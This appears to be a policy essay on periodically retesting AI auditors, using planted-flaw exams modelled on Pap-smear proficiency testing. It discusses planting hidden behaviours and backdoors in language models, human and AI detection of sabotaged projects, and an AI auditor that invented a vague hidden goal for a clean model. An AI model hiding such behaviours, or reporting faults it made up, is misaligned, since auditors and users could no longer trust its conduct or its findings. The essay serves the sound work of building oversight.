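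Auditors found a sabotaged project more suspicious than an honest one in 59% of comparisons. Guessing would give 50%, and the difference could easily be chance. They fully identified a planted problem in 17% of the cases where that was possible. Their average Brier score was 0.264, slightly worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50% every time. The AI model Claude Fable 5.1 fully identified 32% without running any experiments, but the study was too small to show that it was better than the human auditors.

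Auditors with more experience in machine learning or AI safety did not clearly do better. Auditors also did not improve with practice, even though they learned the right answer after every audit. Only 15 people answered the questions about experience, and most auditors completed few audits, so Shenoy and colleagues could easily have missed a real effect. Still, these results are a reason not to assume that a recertification exam on this task would separate good evaluators from bad ones.

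A certifier would have to leave out the hardest problems, because a flaw that nobody finds can't distinguish competent evaluators from incompetent ones. For 16 of the 33 planted problems in the study, no human auditor identified the flaw even partially. But if the exam includes only flaws that a good evaluator can find in two days, passing won't show that an evaluator can catch a careful saboteur, and the certificate should state that limit.

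### Checking the exam before anyone fails it

The closest precedent for such an exam is an American test for people who read Pap smears, the slides of cervical cells that laboratories check for signs of cancer. A 1988 law called for testing these readers periodically, but until 2005 only one state did so, partly because it was hard to reproduce normal working conditions and to agree on the right answers. From then on, readers had to take a test every year, usually on ten slides.

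In *Scientific issues related to the cytology proficiency testing regulations* (Birdsong, Howell and colleagues, 2006), a consortium of professional bodies argued that the cytology proficiency test had serious flaws. Their members had to take the test, so they had a reason to want it weaker. But they had data to support their main complaint, which was that requiring three pathologists to agree on each slide did not ensure that it was a fair question.

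A separate programme for comparing laboratories had also started with slides that three experts agreed on. To qualify, a slide then had to be examined by at least 20 practitioners, at least 90% of whom had to put it in the right broad group. Of the conventional smears that the experts considered mildly abnormal, 31.8% failed the programme's criteria, as did more than half of the slides they considered too poor to read. In another study, 94% of readers gave the expected answer for one mildly abnormal slide, but only 67% did for another.

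Planted flaws in AI models need the same kind of check. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes a screening of 13 models from the AuditBench collection. To pass, a model had to show its hidden behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and far more often than an ordinary model did. Only seven passed. An exam that used the other six could have marked candidates down for missing behaviour that the models did not reliably show.

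Evaluators can also report faults in models that have no planted fault. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), an AI auditor had to describe a model's hidden quirk or conclude that there was none. With one way of questioning an ordinary Llama model, it correctly concluded that there was no quirk in only 8% of trials, and it usually invented a vague goal instead, such as keeping users engaged. With two other approaches, it was correct in around 50% of trials. An examiner should therefore require specific findings with evidence, and decide in advance what to do if a candidate finds a real fault that nobody planted.

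Checking each flaw on 20 practitioners would be hard in a field of a few hundred. An exam with ten new flaws a year would need 200 trials, and the people who did them would know the answers. AI agents could do most of this work, since an examiner can run them many times and discard flaws that are trivial or impossible to find. Their results are only a rough guide to what people find hard, because people and AI models caught partly different problems in the study by Shenoy and colleagues. A few practitioners who aren't due for renewal should therefore try each flaw as well.

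Test material is easier to distribute in AI than in pathology. Glass slides fade, break and have to be shipped, and *Digital Imaging in Cytopathology* describes the complex logistics of getting enough well-checked slides to thousands of laboratories. With AI, an examiner can give every candidate an identical copy of a model. But if a description of the model's flaw leaked, every copy would be useless as a test, so the examiner would need a large stock of flaws and would have to retire them quickly.

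Candidates might also learn to detect traces of how the examiner planted a flaw instead of the flaw itself. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that planting a behaviour through narrow training changes a small, recognisable part of a model, which may make the model easier to audit than one whose bad behaviour arose naturally. Examiners could reduce this problem by using several training methods and giving the clean models harmless extra training too.

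### Testing people, teams and their AI tools

Birdsong and colleagues also objected to testing people alone. Readers who were unsure about a slide often asked a colleague, and many laboratories already used computers to help find suspicious cells, but the test ignored these practices. AI evaluators also consult colleagues, and they rely more on software.

Shenoy and colleagues' results show how much a second auditor can add. With half credit for partial answers, a single human audit scored 21.9% on the planted problems. Taking the better answer from two audits raised this to 33.9%, and pooling all three to six audits of each project raised it to 47.0%. The two higher scores are achievable only if someone can pick the right answer from conflicting reports, a skill that a team test would measure but an individual exam would miss.

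Medical laboratories have the most experience of being tested as whole organisations. *External Quality Assessment Program for Next-Generation Sequencing-Based HIV Drug Resistance Testing* describes proficiency testing as the most common of three outside checks. The other two are rechecking finished work and visiting the site.

Uganda's national tuberculosis laboratory ran such a programme for sites that use a rapid test for the disease. The share of sites with unsatisfactory results fell from 12.5% in the first full round in 2016 to 3.7% in the fourth in 2018, according to *Implementation of GeneXpert MTB/Rif proficiency testing program*. This fall is encouraging, but there appears to have been no comparison group. Staff may have improved through ordinary practice, or got better at testing the programme's samples but not patients' samples.

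Laboratories sometimes cheat by sending a test sample to another laboratory. US rules forbid this even where a laboratory would normally send a patient's sample elsewhere, as McDermott's *What the New CLIA Rules Mean for Labs and At-Home Testing* explains. The *2025 laboratory registry* from CMS, the regulator, lists sanctions for improper referral as well as for failing the tests. AI evaluation firms could share answers far more easily than laboratories can send each other samples, so each firm should get a different version of the case.

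Government AI institutes have already tested the same model together. In 2024 the American, British and Singaporean institutes jointly tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, partly to learn how differences in method affect results, and their international network has since run more joint exercises. Nobody had planted a flaw in the model, so such exercises can show that teams disagree, but not always which team is right. The network could turn its next exercise into a proficiency test by adding a model with known flaws.

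If candidates bring their own AI tools, the exam partly measures who can afford the best model, but banning the tools would test a way of working that few evaluators still use. A scheme could therefore test individuals and teams differently. In the individual test, every candidate would get the same AI assistant and would have to catch mistakes in a report it produced. In the team test, firms would use their usual tools, because clients buy the combined work of the staff and their tools.

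Only the lead auditor or company signatory should have to pass an individual exam. Other team members, including most specialists, would only have to take part in the team test.

### When people should retest, and on what

Birdsong and colleagues wanted to test most Pap smear readers every five years instead of every year, because there was no evidence that their skills declined within a year. There is no such evidence for AI evaluators either, but their work changes much faster than the appearance of cervical cells. To set the interval, a certifier could give the current assessment to samples of people who passed one, two and three years ago, and see when their results fall noticeably. Until it has those results, two years is a reasonable guess.

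Some events should trigger a new assessment regardless of the date:

- The person has done no hands-on evaluation for a year.
- They move into a specialty they have not passed.
- An inspection finds a serious error in their work that they should have caught.
- Methods in their specialty change so much that the old assessment no longer covers the job.

Brundage and colleagues similarly suggest that audit conclusions list the conditions they depend on and lapse when those conditions change. A personal certificate could show that its holder has passed a test on chatbots but not one on AI agents. Clients could then see the gap without waiting for the certificate to expire.

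Dividing the assessment into modules would keep it relevant to each evaluator's work. Everyone could take a common core on test design, statistics and reporting, then add modules in specialties such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and models' hidden goals. But each added module increases the chance of wrongly failing a competent person. If each module wrongly fails 10% of competent people and the errors are independent, a competent person who takes three has a 27% chance of failing at least one. Someone who fails a specialty module should therefore lose certification only in that specialty, and the core should change slowly enough that people rarely need to repeat it.

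The modules need continual updating. A small paid group could write the cases, with members serving two-year terms and being exempt from the modules they write. The group could turn an accident, such as the open internet connection in Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, into an exercise within weeks. It should publish old cases for training and drop any that stop working. Nobody should lose a certificate because of a faulty case, and Birdsong and colleagues wanted the same protection for damaged slides.

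The US rules for Pap smear readers handle failure sensibly. Someone who fails gets a prompt retest. After a second failure, the laboratory must retrain them and have their slides rechecked until they pass a longer test. An evaluator who fails twice could likewise keep working while a certified colleague reviews their conclusions. This protects the people who rely on the work, and it harms a competent evaluator who had two bad days much less than losing the certificate would.

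### Who would run the scheme?

Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit "auditor of auditors" that would set standards, certify auditors, examine the quality of audits, revoke credentials and impose fines for serious violations. A government would give final approval to its standards. The overseer would be outside the civil service so that it could pay enough to compete with AI companies for staff. To keep the industry from capturing it, many of its board members would come from outside both AI development and auditing, and several governments could have the power to appoint and remove members.

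Under this plan, the basic level of certification would cover AI systems, audit methods and ethics. The overseer could also have a second auditor repeat a finished audit with the same access, then compare their conclusions. That is expensive but harder to cheat on than a paperwork check. If the auditors disagreed, the overseer would still have to work out who was right, so it would learn more by planting a flaw in some cases.

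The Federation of American Scientists proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditing firms against minimum standards and assign them to audits, so that developers could no longer choose their own auditors. Fees from developers that opt in would help pay for the work and for new firms to enter the market. Garcia and Siegel Singh, who wrote the proposal, argue that recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies less independent, and that Congress should secure a role for these agencies in overseeing private auditors.

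The overseer would be better at detecting auditors who have fallen behind, because it would examine their work after they qualify. The clearinghouse would do more to stop developers from hiring the most lenient auditor, but its fee is voluntary, so a developer with something to hide could stay out unless governments or insurers gave it a reason to join.

Neither plan depends on periodic retesting, though either body could run it. The overseer could use its existing power to revoke against those who fail. The clearinghouse could assign audits at random among suitable firms, which would make it much easier to learn whether certified auditors find more problems. At present, a careful developer may both choose a certified auditor and have better records, so nobody can separate the effect of certification from the effect of the records.

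### A trial that could settle the question

An AI certifier could avoid American medicine's long dispute over the effects of recertification by introducing the rule to evaluation teams in random order. Half of the teams would face recertification in the first year and the rest in the second, so no team would be permanently exempt.

Randomly assigning whole teams to two groups is better than assigning individuals, because teammates share what they learn. All the teams would receive cases with planted flaws before the first group is assessed and again a year later, before the second group is assessed. The main result would be the share of flaws each group found. Researchers should also count false alarms, since a team afraid of missing flaws might report everything.

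Different people must write the trial's cases and the exam's, and the trial must include kinds of flaw that the exam doesn't cover. Otherwise the trial might show only that people who study for an exam get better at that exam. Where a developer agrees, some cases should arrive as ordinary paid work, so that teams don't know when they are being tested. The people who mark the reports should not know which group a team belongs to.

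Researchers should compare the groups as randomly assigned, including teams that refused the assessment or lost staff over it. If a team's best tester quits rather than take the exam, the team will probably find fewer flaws, and that decline is part of the rule's effect. Comparing people who passed with everyone else would bring back the selection effect that makes much of the evidence on doctors hard to interpret.

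The small size of the field limits what a trial could detect. Suppose 40 teams each get ten planted flaws to find at the end of the year, and recertified teams find 50% while the others find 40%. If some teams are consistently better than others, the 95% confidence interval around that ten-point gain might run from three points worse to 23 points better. Giving each team 20 flaws would reduce the margin of error only from about 13 points to 12. Doubling the number of teams would reduce it to about nine, but there may not be 80 teams in the field.

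Comparing each team with its own earlier results and including companies' internal teams would help a first trial detect a benefit, but it could still reliably detect only a large one. The trial would be useful anyway, because a rule that takes thousands of hours a year and may drive people away should have a fairly large benefit.

It would be harder to tell whether recertification improves teams' work more than the exercises alone. Teams preparing for an assessment spend days looking for flaws and learning what they missed, and they might improve just as much if nothing depended on the result. To test this, a third group could do the same exercises and get feedback, but with no pass mark. If it did as well as the recertified group, a regulator could require the exercises without threatening to withdraw certificates. Splitting 40 teams into three groups would leave each too small to give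 a clear answer in one year, so this comparison may have to wait for a second trial or for several countries to pool their results.

Before the trial starts, the certifier should publish what result would justify keeping the rule. It might require that recertified teams find at least ten percentage points more of the flaws and raise no more false alarms, and that fewer than one in 20 evaluators leave because of the exam. Otherwise, a certifier that earns fees from renewals could present almost any result as a success.

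Building and checking the cases could take much of 2027, so a trial would probably finish too late to inform California's first criteria for independent verification organizations, which are due by January 2028. But the state could ask applicants to take part in the trial, then use the results to decide whether to require retesting.
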